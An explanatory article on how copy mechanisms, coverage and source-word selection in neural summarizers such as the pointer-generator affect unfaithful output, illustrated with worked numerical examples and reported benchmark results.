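# Copy mechanisms and focus attention in neural summarization

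## How neural summarizers work and what counts as unfaithful

Automatic summarization shortens a long text while keeping its main information. Extractive systems copy sentences or phrases from the source document. Abstractive systems use new wording, and since about 2015 most of them have been neural networks that generate one word at a time. Their sentences are usually fluent, but quite often contain a name or an event with no basis in the document.

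Copy mechanisms and focus attention modify the part of a neural summarizer that writes the summary. A copy mechanism lets the network take its next word directly from the source. Focus attention lets the network choose any word in its vocabulary but raises the scores of words related to the source. Researchers developed both for the specialized summarizers of roughly 2016 to 2021, but newer models still write unfaithful summaries. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and unsupported claims were the main failure for all three.

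### From source document to next word

A sequence-to-sequence model has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the document as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token $i$ into a vector $h_i$, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder writes the summary one token per step, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) uses recurrent networks for both halves, which process tokens in order and carry a running state forward. *Focus Attention* (Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) uses Transformers, in which each token's vector draws directly on the vectors of other tokens. The outline below applies to both designs.

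Cross-attention connects the halves. At step $t$ the decoder computes a weight $a_{t,i}$ for every source token, with the weights summing to one, and averages the encoder's vectors accordingly:

$$h^*_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, h_i$$

The decoder uses this average, the context vector, when it chooses the next token. A weight of 0.60 on a source token means that its vector makes up 60% of the average, but the decoder may still write a different token. See and colleagues give the example of a decoder that attends to "victorious" and "win" in the source and writes "beat".

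From the context vector and its own state, the decoder computes a raw score, or logit, $z_{t,w}$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in both papers. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_{\text{vocab}}(w) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,w})}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_{t,v})}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds relative to every other token by about 2.7, whatever the logits were before.

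In an invented example, the entire source is "Leahy leaves Falkirk for Walsall", the decoder has so far written "Walsall have signed", and there are only four candidates for the next token.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | In the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy | 2.0 | 0.46 | no |
| defender | 1.5 | 0.28 | no |
| Leahy | 1.0 | 0.17 | yes |
| Falkirk | 0.5 | 0.10 | yes |

(The output probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Cross-attention puts 0.60 on "Leahy", 0.25 on "Falkirk" and 0.05 on each of "leaves", "for" and "Walsall". Although the correct word, "Leahy", gets most of the attention, the unsupported "Paddy" is still the most probable word, at 2.7 times the probability of "Leahy". The softmax formula doesn't tie the most probable word to the attention weights. The weights influence the logits only through the context vector, and the rest of the network can outweigh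 them.

### Training and search

Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to reference summaries, the human-written summaries paired with the training documents. For a reference $\hat{y}$ of $m$ tokens and a source $X$, the quantity to minimize is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{1:t-1}, X)$$

In the invented example, the loss at this step would be 1.79 if the reference continued with "Leahy" and only 0.79 if it continued with "Paddy". The formula conditions on the source but has no separate penalty for contradicting it or going beyond it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this kind of training does not necessarily reward faithfulness. If a reference contains a name that is missing from the source, training still raises the probability of that name.

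During training, the decoder continues from the reference summary's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake becomes context for everything that follows. Some researchers blame this mismatch, known as exposure bias, for unsupported output. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) describes the link as tentative and notes that the evidence comes from machine translation.

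There are far too many possible summaries to score them all, so the decoder uses a search procedure, usually beam search. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial summaries, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, adds up the log-probabilities and again keeps the best $k$. See et al. and Aralikatte et al. both used $k = 4$.

With $k = 2$, beam search in the invented example would keep "Walsall have signed Paddy" and "Walsall have signed defender" and drop the version with "Leahy". The order of the remaining two can still change. If the best continuation after "Paddy" had probability 0.5 and the best one after "defender" had 0.9, the products would be 0.23 and 0.25, and the "defender" version would rank first. Beam search ranks summaries only by probability. A wider beam finds more probable summaries, which helps faithfulness only if the model already gives supported summaries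 the higher probability.

### Why a fluent word can beat a supported one

A decoder is also a language model. It learns which words tend to follow others from the training summaries and from any earlier training on general text. Aralikatte and colleagues motivate focus attention with the worry that this language model can "overwhelm" the information from the source.

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, measured how often a summarizer's predictions depend on the source article. They studied BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, on XSum, a benchmark of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. At each step they compared the full summarizer's probabilities with those of two models that had no access to the article: the same summarizer with its input removed, and BART as it was before any training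 on summaries. Both article-free models came close to the full model's probabilities in 17.6% of steps, while neither did in 69.6%, where the article therefore made a real difference.

About half of that 17.6% consists of prepositions and determiners, which a model can predict without the source article. Some of the rest are names. For example, BART produces "Khan" after "Sadiq" with or without the source. This completion was correct, and most like it probably are, but they show that a model can fill in part of a name from memory.

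"Paddy" is a somewhat different case, since no habit of English makes it the obvious word after "signed". Here the explanation of van der Poel and colleagues fits better. They propose that when a model is uncertain about the next token, it falls back on tokens that were frequent in training. As a measure of uncertainty they used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and they computed it on 500 XSum reference summaries in which human annotators had marked unsupported spans. For a Transformer without pretraining, entropy averaged 4.20 at the first token of an unsupported span and 3.69 at supported tokens. For BART the figures were 3.12 and 2.39. (The invented step has an entropy of 1.24, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four tokens.)

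So unsupported spans tend to begin where the model's predictions are uncertain. It is less clear whether frequent words are to blame. Van der Poel and colleagues hypothesize that they are, so whenever entropy is high, they subtract a share of the log-probability that a language model without the source assigns to the token. One automatic factuality score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the smaller model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, while another fell for both. They trust the score that rose because its underlying model was trained on XSum and the other's was not. But the gain for BART is tiny, and I would expect a larger one if word frequency were the main cause.

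A short BBC report from XSum, reproduced in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done!* (Narayan, Simões and colleagues, 2022), illustrates this uncertainty. It covers a footballer's move from Falkirk to Walsall and refers to him as "Leahy, 24", with no first name. Using beam search, the pretrained summarizer PEGASUS wrote that Walsall had signed "defender Paddy Leahy". When the same model drew its words at random from the more probable candidates, five attempts gave five other first names: Adam, Matt, Tyrone, Jason and Chris. The journalist's summary has "Luke". The model had evidently learned to put a first name before the surname, even though the article didn't provide one.

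Leaving the first name out would have been safe, but likelihood training does not reward the omission when the reference summary includes a first name. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward language models in general for guessing plausibly rather than admitting uncertainty.

### Faithful, factual, intrinsic, extrinsic

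A summary is faithful if the source states or implies everything in it, even if the wording differs. Anything unsupported is a hallucination, and Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. Their running example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who has just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and whose main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan.

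- **Faithful:** "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election."
- **Intrinsic hallucination:** "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of mayor are both in the article, but nothing in it makes Khan a former mayor.
- **Extrinsic hallucination:** "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel appears nowhere in the article.
- **Factual, though extrinsic:** the "2016" in "2016 London mayoral election". The article does not give the year, but the year is right.

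Factual means true of the world, which is a separate question from faithfulness. A perfectly faithful summary of a mistaken article would be false.

In the invented example, "Paddy" is an extrinsic hallucination. A summary that ended at "Walsall have signed Falkirk" would be an intrinsic one, since both clubs are in the source but the player moved, not the club. The difference matters a good deal for copy mechanisms because a decoder that could only copy would never produce "Paddy" but could still produce "Walsall have signed Falkirk".

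Researchers disagree about whether adding a true detail that is not in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that improve the summary and are factual given background knowledge, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Their position is reasonable, since a reader of the football story is better off with "Luke". But the same guesswork produces both "Luke" and "Paddy", and a reader cannot use the source to check which is right.

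The meanings of these terms have also shifted. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and keeps intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still defines hallucination relative to the source document but limits intrinsic hallucination to contradictions of it. Work on copy mechanisms and focus attention uses the older, source-based sense.

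### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Two news benchmarks supply most of the evidence on these methods. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. CNN/DailyMail pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with their bullet-point highlights.

| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 204,045 | 287,226 |
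| Validation pairs | 11,332 | 13,368 |
| Test pairs | 11,334 | 11,490 |
| Average article | 431 words | 781 tokens |
| Average summary | 23 words, one sentence | 56 tokens, 3.75 sentences |
| Single words in the summary that are new | 35.8% | 16.8% |
| Word pairs in the summary that are new | 83.5% | 54.3% |

The last two rows give Aralikatte and colleagues' figures for the share of the reference summary's wording that does not occur in the article. Their CNN/DailyMail figures are the original XSum paper's figures for the CNN half alone. The Daily Mail figures are 17.0% and 53.8%, so the comparison still holds. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) counted slightly differently and found a wider gap, with 39.2% new single words in XSum and 12.4% in CNN/DailyMail.

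A summary can be faithful even when it uses words that are not in the article. The Leahy article calls him a left-back, which is enough to support "defender". But copying can achieve only so much on XSum, because over a third of the words in its reference summaries do not appear in the article.

Much of this follows from how XSum was built. BBC articles open with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's own author and labeled separately in the page's code. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. The model's input therefore lacks the sentence in which a journalist would normally introduce people by their full names. That is presumably why the Leahy article gives only a surname. The removed sentence had already supplied "Luke", along with a "two-year contract" that the remaining text does not mention either. Training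 on such pairs regularly rewards a model for adding details it cannot get from the document, and annotators found unsupported material in most of the reference summaries they checked.

Maynez and colleagues' annotations are still used to test whether models can recognize unfaithful summaries. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) includes 1,250 items based on them, in which a model must judge whether an XSum summary is faithful to its article.

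### How researchers score a summary

ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference summary, without using the source document. ROUGE-1 is based on single words, ROUGE-2 on word pairs, and ROUGE-L on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both summaries.

The entailment score is a classifier's estimate of how well the document logically supports the summary. Maynez et al. and Aralikatte et al. both used BERT, a pretrained language model, as the classifier, after further training it on sentence pairs that people had labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other.

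Question-answering metrics such as FEQA generate questions whose answers are names and noun phrases in the summary, then use a second model to answer those questions from the document. The score is the average word overlap between the second model's answers and the summary's names and phrases.

All three scores are imperfect proxies for human judgment, and they can rank the same summaries differently. Suppose the reference in the invented example is "Walsall have signed Luke Leahy". Under ROUGE-1 (as an F1 score, which balances missing words against superfluous ones), a summary with "Luke Leahy" gets 1.00, one with plain "Leahy" gets 0.89 and one with "Paddy Leahy" gets 0.80. The faithful summary, with plain "Leahy", therefore scores lower than one that adds a first name by a lucky guess. For question answering, take the single question "Who have Walsall signed?", to which the source answers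 "Leahy". Plain "Leahy" gets 1.00, while "Luke Leahy" and "Paddy Leahy" both get 0.67, so an answer with an invented first name still gets two-thirds of the full score. For entailment, faithfulness requires the document to entail the summary, yet Aralikatte and colleagues describe their score as the probability that the summary entails the document, and Maynez and colleagues describe it both ways.

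## Copying source words with a pointer-generator

In the invented Walsall example, the decoder puts 60% of its attention on "Leahy" but gives the word a probability of only 0.17. A copy mechanism raises that probability by using attention weights, or something close to them, as output probabilities. The pointer-generator of See and colleagues combines these copy probabilities with the ordinary vocabulary probabilities. It builds on papers from 2015 and 2016 that differ in when the network may copy and in how copied words compete with generated ones.

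### Pointer networks and hard switches

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) first developed the pointer mechanism, in *Pointer Networks*, for geometric problems such as finding the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. The answer is a list of input points, so the number of possible outputs grows with the input, but an ordinary decoder has a fixed output vocabulary. When they added attention to an ordinary decoder, they noticed that the attention was already "pointing" at the correct answer. They therefore dropped the vocabulary and used the attention weights as the output distribution, so the probability of choosing input $i$ at step $t$ is $a_{t,i}$. On sets of 50 points, the pointer network got the polygon exactly right 72.6% of the time, against 38.9% for a decoder that used attention only to build a context vector.

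A pointer network can only copy words from the source. In the Walsall example, it would output "Leahy" with probability 0.60 and could never output "Paddy". But it also could not output "Walsall have signed", because "have" and "signed" are not in the source.

*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) and *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) then combined a pointer with a vocabulary, mainly to handle rare words. A decoder with a fixed vocabulary has to write a placeholder for any word outside it, and in news the missing words are often the most important names. Both papers, which share some researchers, added a switch, a small network that selects at each step between generating a word from the vocabulary and pointing to one in the source.

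They trained the switch with labels that marked a summary word for pointing if it was outside the vocabulary (or, in some experiments, if it was a named entity) and for generation otherwise, even if the word was in the source. Pointing was therefore rare. In one version of the Gigaword headline data, Gulcehre and colleagues had 2.7 pointers per 100 training examples, and ROUGE-1 rose from 34.87 to 35.19. Pointing at entities gave them 161 pointers per 100 examples but no larger gain (34.89 to 35.11). They suspected that their preprocessing, which replaced names with numbers, had already removed most of the difficulty. Nallapati and colleagues found that their model pointed accurately at names and even phrases, but judged the overall improvement not significant.

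A hard switch also scores generating a word and pointing to it separately. At test time, Gulcehre and colleagues' model multiplies the vocabulary probabilities by the switch's probability of generating, multiplies the pointer's probabilities by the remainder, and picks the highest single score. If the switch gives 0.65 to generating in the Walsall example, and the pointer uses the attention weights, "Paddy" scores 0.30, "Leahy" as a pointed word scores 0.21, and "Leahy" as a generated word scores 0.11. The model picks "Paddy", although the two scores for "Leahy" add up to 0.32.

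### CopyNet's shared softmax

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, did add them up. Their model, CopyNet, computes a generation score $g(w)$ for every vocabulary word and a separate copy score $c_i$ for every source position, then puts all the scores through one softmax. For a word that is in both the vocabulary and the source,

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{g(w)} + \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} e^{c_i}\Big)$$

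where $x_i$ is the source word at position $i$ and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A word that is only in the vocabulary keeps the first term, and a word that is only in the source keeps the second.

CopyNet learns when to copy without labels. If the next reference word is in the source, raising its copy score reduces the training loss. If it isn't, every copy score takes probability away from the correct word, so training lowers them all. After copying a word, CopyNet also feeds the encoder's vector for that word into the decoder, which helps it move on to the next source word and copy whole phrases.

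On a Chinese dataset of short news posts, a word-based CopyNet reached a ROUGE-1 of 35.0 with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, while an attention model without copying had scored 26.8 with 50,000. But a summary can copy words from an article and still misstate it. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the article says it is too early for magnesium batteries to go into mass production and replace lithium ones. CopyNet copied the words for mass production and replacement, but its summary made the opposite claim, that mass production of magnesium batteries will replace lithium batteries.

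### The pointer-generator step by step

See and colleagues also let the model copy any source word, but they simplify the mechanism. They use the cross-attention weights as the copy distribution because they reason that attending to a word and copying it are similar enough to share one set of weights. They also compute an explicit generation probability, $p_{\text{gen}}$, which lets the network raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once. CopyNet's generation probability is only implicit, as the vocabulary's share of $Z$.

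At step $t$, with decoder state $s_t$, the model works as follows.

1. It scores each source token against the decoder state and applies softmax to get the attention weights:

$$e_{t,i} = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b_{\text{attn}}), \qquad a_t = \text{softmax}(e_t)$$

2. It uses these weights to compute the context vector $h^*_t$, as any decoder with cross-attention does.

3. It passes $s_t$ and $h^*_t$ through two linear layers and a softmax to get the vocabulary distribution $P_{\text{vocab}}$.

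4. It computes the generation probability from the context vector, the decoder state and the decoder's current input $x_t$, which represents the previous summary word:

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_{h^*}^\top h^*_t + w_s^\top s_t + w_x^\top x_t + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

5. It mixes the two distributions:

$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} a_{t,i} \;+\; p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

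The sum covers every place where $w$ occurs in the source. If "Leahy" appeared twice, with weights of 0.35 and 0.25, the sum would include both. The other symbols ($v$, the $W$s, the $w$s with subscripts and the $b$s) are parameters the network learns.

With $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.5$, the Walsall example comes out like this:

| Next token | Vocabulary probability | Attention weight | Final probability |
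|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Paddy | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Falkirk | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| defender | 0.28 | 0 | 0.14 |
| leaves, for, Walsall (each) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

"Leahy" is now the most probable word, and it remains more probable than "Paddy" as long as $p_{\text{gen}}$ is below about 0.68. "Paddy" is still possible, though, and copying has also raised the probability of "Falkirk" from 0.10 to 0.18. This makes the intrinsic hallucination "Walsall have signed Falkirk" more likely, because the formula adds copy probability to any source word that gets attention, whether or not it fits.

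The training loss is the same as before, with the mixture in place of $P_{\text{vocab}}$. If the reference continues with "Leahy", the loss at this step falls from 1.79 to 0.96. The model also learns when to copy, because the derivative of $P(w)$ with respect to $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the vocabulary probability of $w$ minus its total attention. For "Leahy" this is 0.17 − 0.60, which is negative, so training on a reference with "Leahy" lowers $p_{\text{gen}}$, while a reference with "Paddy" raises it. The balance the model learns between copying and generating therefore depends on how much of the reference wording appears in the articles.

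### Words outside the vocabulary

The mixture assigns probabilities over an extended vocabulary of the fixed vocabulary plus every word in the current source. For a source word outside the fixed vocabulary, $P_{\text{vocab}}$ is zero, but the copy term still gives it a nonzero probability. In the table, this lets the model output "Leaves", "for" and "Walsall".

Copying helps most with rare names. If "Leahy" were missing from the fixed vocabulary, the plain decoder could not write it at all, but the pointer-generator would give it a probability of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. That is still slightly more than "Paddy", which would get 0.27 once the three remaining vocabulary words shared the vocabulary's probability. A bigger vocabulary does not seem to be a good substitute for copying. The baseline in See and colleagues' paper, the same network without copying, scored a little worse with 150,000 words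 than with 50,000.

### Coverage

Copying does nothing to stop a summarizer from repeating itself. For an article about the football club Porto, the pointer-generator wrote the same sentence about the striker Jackson Martinez three times. See and colleagues therefore added coverage, adapted from machine translation, to keep track of where the decoder has already looked. The coverage vector is the sum of all earlier attention weights:

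$$c_t = \sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} a_{t'}$$

The model uses it in two ways. It adds a term $w_c c_{t,i}$ inside the tanh of the attention formula, so that the network knows how much attention each token has already received. During training it also pays a penalty for looking at the same place again:

$$\text{covloss}_t = \sum_i \min(a_{t,i}, c_{t,i})$$

Suppose the only earlier attention comes from the step in the table. If the next step spreads its attention in exactly the same way, the loss is 1, the maximum. If it puts 0.80 on "Falkirk" and 0.05 on each of the other four words, the loss is 0.25 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.45. The loss does not penalize the decoder for ignoring a source token, because a summary should skip most of the article, whereas a translation needs to cover every source word roughly equally.

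See and colleagues added coverage for the last 3,000 training iterations, weighting its loss the same as the main loss. The coverage loss fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. The extra input alone had no visible effect on repetition, and using the penalty from the start interfered with learning to summarize. To reduce repetition, Nallapati and colleagues had divided each new attention score by the attention the same token had already received. See and colleagues tried this too and found that it distorted the attention and hurt performance.

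### Results on CNN/DailyMail

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without copying | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

Copying adds 5.1 points of ROUGE-1 and coverage adds another 3.1, both far outside the 95% confidence interval of at most 0.25 points either way. The copy mechanism adds only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million, and coverage adds only 512. The pointer-generator took fewer than 230,000 training iterations, compared with about 600,000 for the baseline.

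Even so, the best version scored slightly below a program that prints the first three sentences of the article. See and colleagues suggest this is because news articles put the most important information first and because ROUGE favors the original phrasing, since a paraphrase can differ from a single reference in many ways. They point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary of one article but would score zero. The same bias must also raise a copying model's score to some extent. Part of the 5.1 points may come from copied phrases matching the references more often, which is weak evidence that the summaries are true to the article.

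### Were the summaries more accurate?

See and colleagues write that the pointer-generator almost always copies factual details correctly and that there are "no fabrications". Their evidence is example summaries of eight articles, and they did not count errors across the test set. In these examples, the baseline reported that Porto had won 2-0 when it had lost 6-1 to Bayern Munich. It also called a New Zealand rugby player Dutch and invented a United Nations peacekeeping force in Egypt. The copying models made none of these mistakes.

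But copied summaries also contain errors. In See and colleagues' lead example, the source article reports that Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, planned to fight corruption in the country and curb violence in its northeast. The pointer-generator without coverage wrote that he plans to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". The model joined two copied fragments into a plan that the article doesn't report, yet See and colleagues label the summary accurate. Such splices are easy to miss because every word comes from the source.

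*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) reports hand-labeled errors for ten summarizers, including the pointer-generator with and without coverage. Coverage removed most repetition but showed "limits in faithful content generation". *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced a benchmark with human judgments of 1,250 CNN/DailyMail summaries from five systems, again including the pointer-generator. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) reports that about 70% of these summaries are factual and attributes this to how extractive they are. The figure combines all five systems, only two of which have a copy mechanism, so it cannot show how much copying contributed.

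### Over-copying

The pointer-generator with coverage copies 35% of its summary sentences whole from the article, compared with 1.3% in the reference summaries. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) confirmed that the model mostly copies phrases, sentences and sometimes several consecutive sentences, so it effectively performs extractive summarization.

The generation probability also reflects the model's tendency to copy. It averages about 0.30 early in training and rises to about 0.53 by the end, but drops to 0.17 at test time. See and colleagues' explanation amounts to exposure bias. During training, the reference summary repeatedly steers the decoder away from the article's wording. At test time there is no reference summary to do this, so once the decoder has copied three words of a sentence, it can easily go on to copy the fourth and those after it.

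In *Point-less*, Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019) suggest that the success of copying early in training is a further cause, because it leaves the part of the network that generates words from the vocabulary undertrained.

Coverage makes the problem somewhat worse. In Boutkan and colleagues' reimplementation, the share of four-word sequences that were not in the article fell from 16.3% to 12.8% when they added coverage. A decoder that may not return to a passage can still copy as it moves forward through the text.

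### What the generation probability responds to

See and colleagues observed that $p_{\text{gen}}$ is highest "at times of uncertainty", such as the start of a sentence, the join between two copied fragments, or a full stop that cuts a copied sentence short. *To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) tested this on the released CNN/DailyMail model with coverage, measuring uncertainty as entropy separately for the vocabulary and copy distributions.

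The correlation between $p_{\text{gen}}$ and the entropy of the vocabulary distribution was −0.47, so the model tends to generate when that distribution is concentrated on a few words. The correlation with the entropy of the copy distribution was positive but weak, at 0.12. Roughly, the model tends to rely on whichever distribution is more concentrated. This helps in a case like "Paddy", where the vocabulary distribution is spread over several candidates while the attention is concentrated on one name.

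Part of speech alone explained 59% of the variance in $p_{\text{gen}}$, while the two entropies together explained 27%. The model is most likely to copy currency symbols, interjections, number signs and proper nouns. It is most likely to generate punctuation and words such as "where" and "when", which can join clauses. Sentence-final punctuation had an average $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.915, compared with 0.204 for all tokens, and made up 92% of the tokens with $p_{\text{gen}}$ above 0.95.

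Much of what looks like generation is copying a sentence and ending it early. This is real compression and usually safe, but it can change the meaning. In one article, a signing is described as "something of a coup for munster", and the sentence continues that head coach Anthony Foley believes the player will be a great addition. The pointer-generator with coverage ended the sentence after Foley's name, which made the signing a coup for him too.

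A high $p_{\text{gen}}$ does not guarantee new wording, because the vocabulary contains most source words and the model often generates the same word it would have copied. Of the five-word sequences in the model's summaries that end in a sentence-final mark, 52% also occur in the article, compared with 12% in the reference summaries.

Wilber and colleagues also trained a pointer-generator on XSum, where $p_{\text{gen}}$ averaged 0.828. A high value is expected from the training formula because so many reference words are missing from the articles. With $p_{\text{gen}}$ at that average, the model in the Walsall example again favors "Paddy", with a probability of 0.38 against 0.24 for "Leahy". The model does lower $p_{\text{gen}}$ for proper nouns, so the average somewhat understates how much it copies them, but the example shows how little a copy mechanism can do when the model has learned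 to give it so little weight.

### Attempts to make the model copy less

Weber and colleagues added a penalty to beam search that favors words generated from the vocabulary over copied words. This controls the amount of copying without retraining, but the model relies on the pointer as much as before.

Boutkan and colleagues saw this as a clear drawback and changed the training instead. Their pointer dropout switches off copying for a random fifth of the training summaries, so that the model has to learn to generate words from its vocabulary. They also tried two penalties on copying. The simple one adds a term proportional to $1 - p_{\text{gen}}$ to the loss at every step. The word-prior penalty increases that term when the attention falls on common words, so that copying "for" is penalized heavily and copying "Leahy" hardly at all.

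| | $p_{\text{gen}}$ late in training | $p_{\text{gen}}$ at test time | New four-word sequences | New sentences | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pointer-generator | 0.54 | 0.18 | 12.8% | 79.5% | 38.14 |
| Pointer dropout | 0.67 | 0.17 | 11.5% | 75.9% | 38.35 |
| Simple penalty | 0.77 | 0.32 | 18.7% | 86.6% | 37.63 |
| Word-prior penalty | 0.86 | 0.36 | 25.5% | 92.0% | 36.48 |
| Reference summaries | – | – | 81.9% | 99.0% | – |

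With dropout, the model generated more in training but returned to copying at test time, and it produced slightly fewer new sequences than before, the opposite of what Boutkan and colleagues had hoped. The word-prior penalty doubled the number of new four-word sequences, but the model's summaries still had far less new wording than the references. Only 1.4% of their single words were new, against 17% in the references. Boutkan and colleagues also found that the model could copy a full sentence even while $p_{\text{gen}}$ was high, which they attribute to the sizes of the two distributions. The copy distribution divides its probability among about 400 source tokens and the vocabulary distribution among 50,000 words, so even a small copying share can make a source word the most likely choice.

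*Concept Pointer Network for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) describes a pointer that can select a more general concept in place of a source word. On Gigaword, it raised the share of summary words that don't appear in the source from 14.3% to 17.2%. Masks and learned selectors instead limit which source words the model may copy.

New wording is an improvement only if it is faithful to the source, and Boutkan and colleagues did not test whether it was. They argue that the new words are probably valid rephrasings because most of the frequent ones are verbs, such as "says", "beat" and "scored". This argument is weak, since "beat" is the word that the baseline got wrong about Porto.

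Wilber and colleagues looked at what happens to the content when the model has to generate. They set a floor $p_{\min}$ under the generation probability of the CNN/DailyMail model:

$$p^*_{\text{gen}} = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

One of their test articles reports that the footballer Raheem Sterling, aged 20, has managed six goals this season and is not ready to sign a new contract with Liverpool. With a floor of 0.5, the summary is still copied text. At 0.75, "contract" becomes "deal" and "managed" becomes "scored", but a second sentence lists three goals instead of six. At 1, which turns copying off, the summary opens with a match between Manchester United and Manchester City that the article never mentions, and it lists the player's age as 19 instead of 20.

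They saw similar patterns in other randomly chosen summaries, though they did not count errors there either. The experiment is also somewhat harsh, because the vocabulary side of the model never generated a summary alone during training. Still, it supports See and colleagues' claim about accuracy better than their own examples do, because it changes only the amount of copying in a single trained model, and invented details appear as copying decreases.

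## Selecting which source words to copy

A pointer-generator copies the words it attends to. But training rewards any attention weights that make the next reference word more probable, and attending to a word can help even when the word isn't worth copying, such as "victorious" when the decoder writes "beat". *Self-Attention Guided Copy Mechanism for Abstractive Summarization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what can go wrong, using a source sentence about two US senators blocking 11 of President Obama's nominees in protest at a plan to move Guantanamo detainees to Kansas. A Transformer with an ordinary copy mechanism wrote "us senators block 11 from pentago justice posts", leaving out Obama, the nominees and Guantanamo.

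Several later methods keep the copy mechanism but give it better information about which words matter.

### Bottom-up attention

In *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018) trained a separate tagger to predict which source words belong in the summary. To make its training labels, they found the longest stretches of words that each article shares with its reference summary and labeled those words 1 and all others 0. If the reference in the Walsall example were "Walsall have signed Luke Leahy", "Leahy" and "Walsall" would get a 1. The tagger is a recurrent network that reads the article in both directions and gives each source token a probability $q_i$ of being labeled 1.

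The summarizer is an ordinary pointer-generator, trained without the tagger. The two come together only at test time, when a threshold $\epsilon$ removes low-scoring words from the copy distribution and the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to one:

$$\tilde{a}_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_{t,i}}{\sum_{j:\,q_j > \epsilon} a_{t,j}} & \text{if } q_i > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

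The new weights replace the old ones in the mixture of copying and generating. Gehrmann and colleagues used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2, which are low enough to let through many words the summary does not need. The table applies a threshold of 0.15 to the Walsall example, with invented tagger scores and $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.5$.

| Source word | Tagger score | Copy weight before | Copy weight after | Final probability before | Final probability after |
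|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Falkirk | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Walsall | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| leaves | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| for | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

The mask makes "Walsall have signed Falkirk" much less likely, but not impossible. It only changes the copy probabilities, so the decoder can still generate "Falkirk" from the vocabulary, and "Paddy" stays at 0.23. A tagging mistake can also make the mask remove a word that should be copied. If "Leahy" had scored 0.10, "Walsall" would be the only word left to copy, and its final probability would be 0.50.

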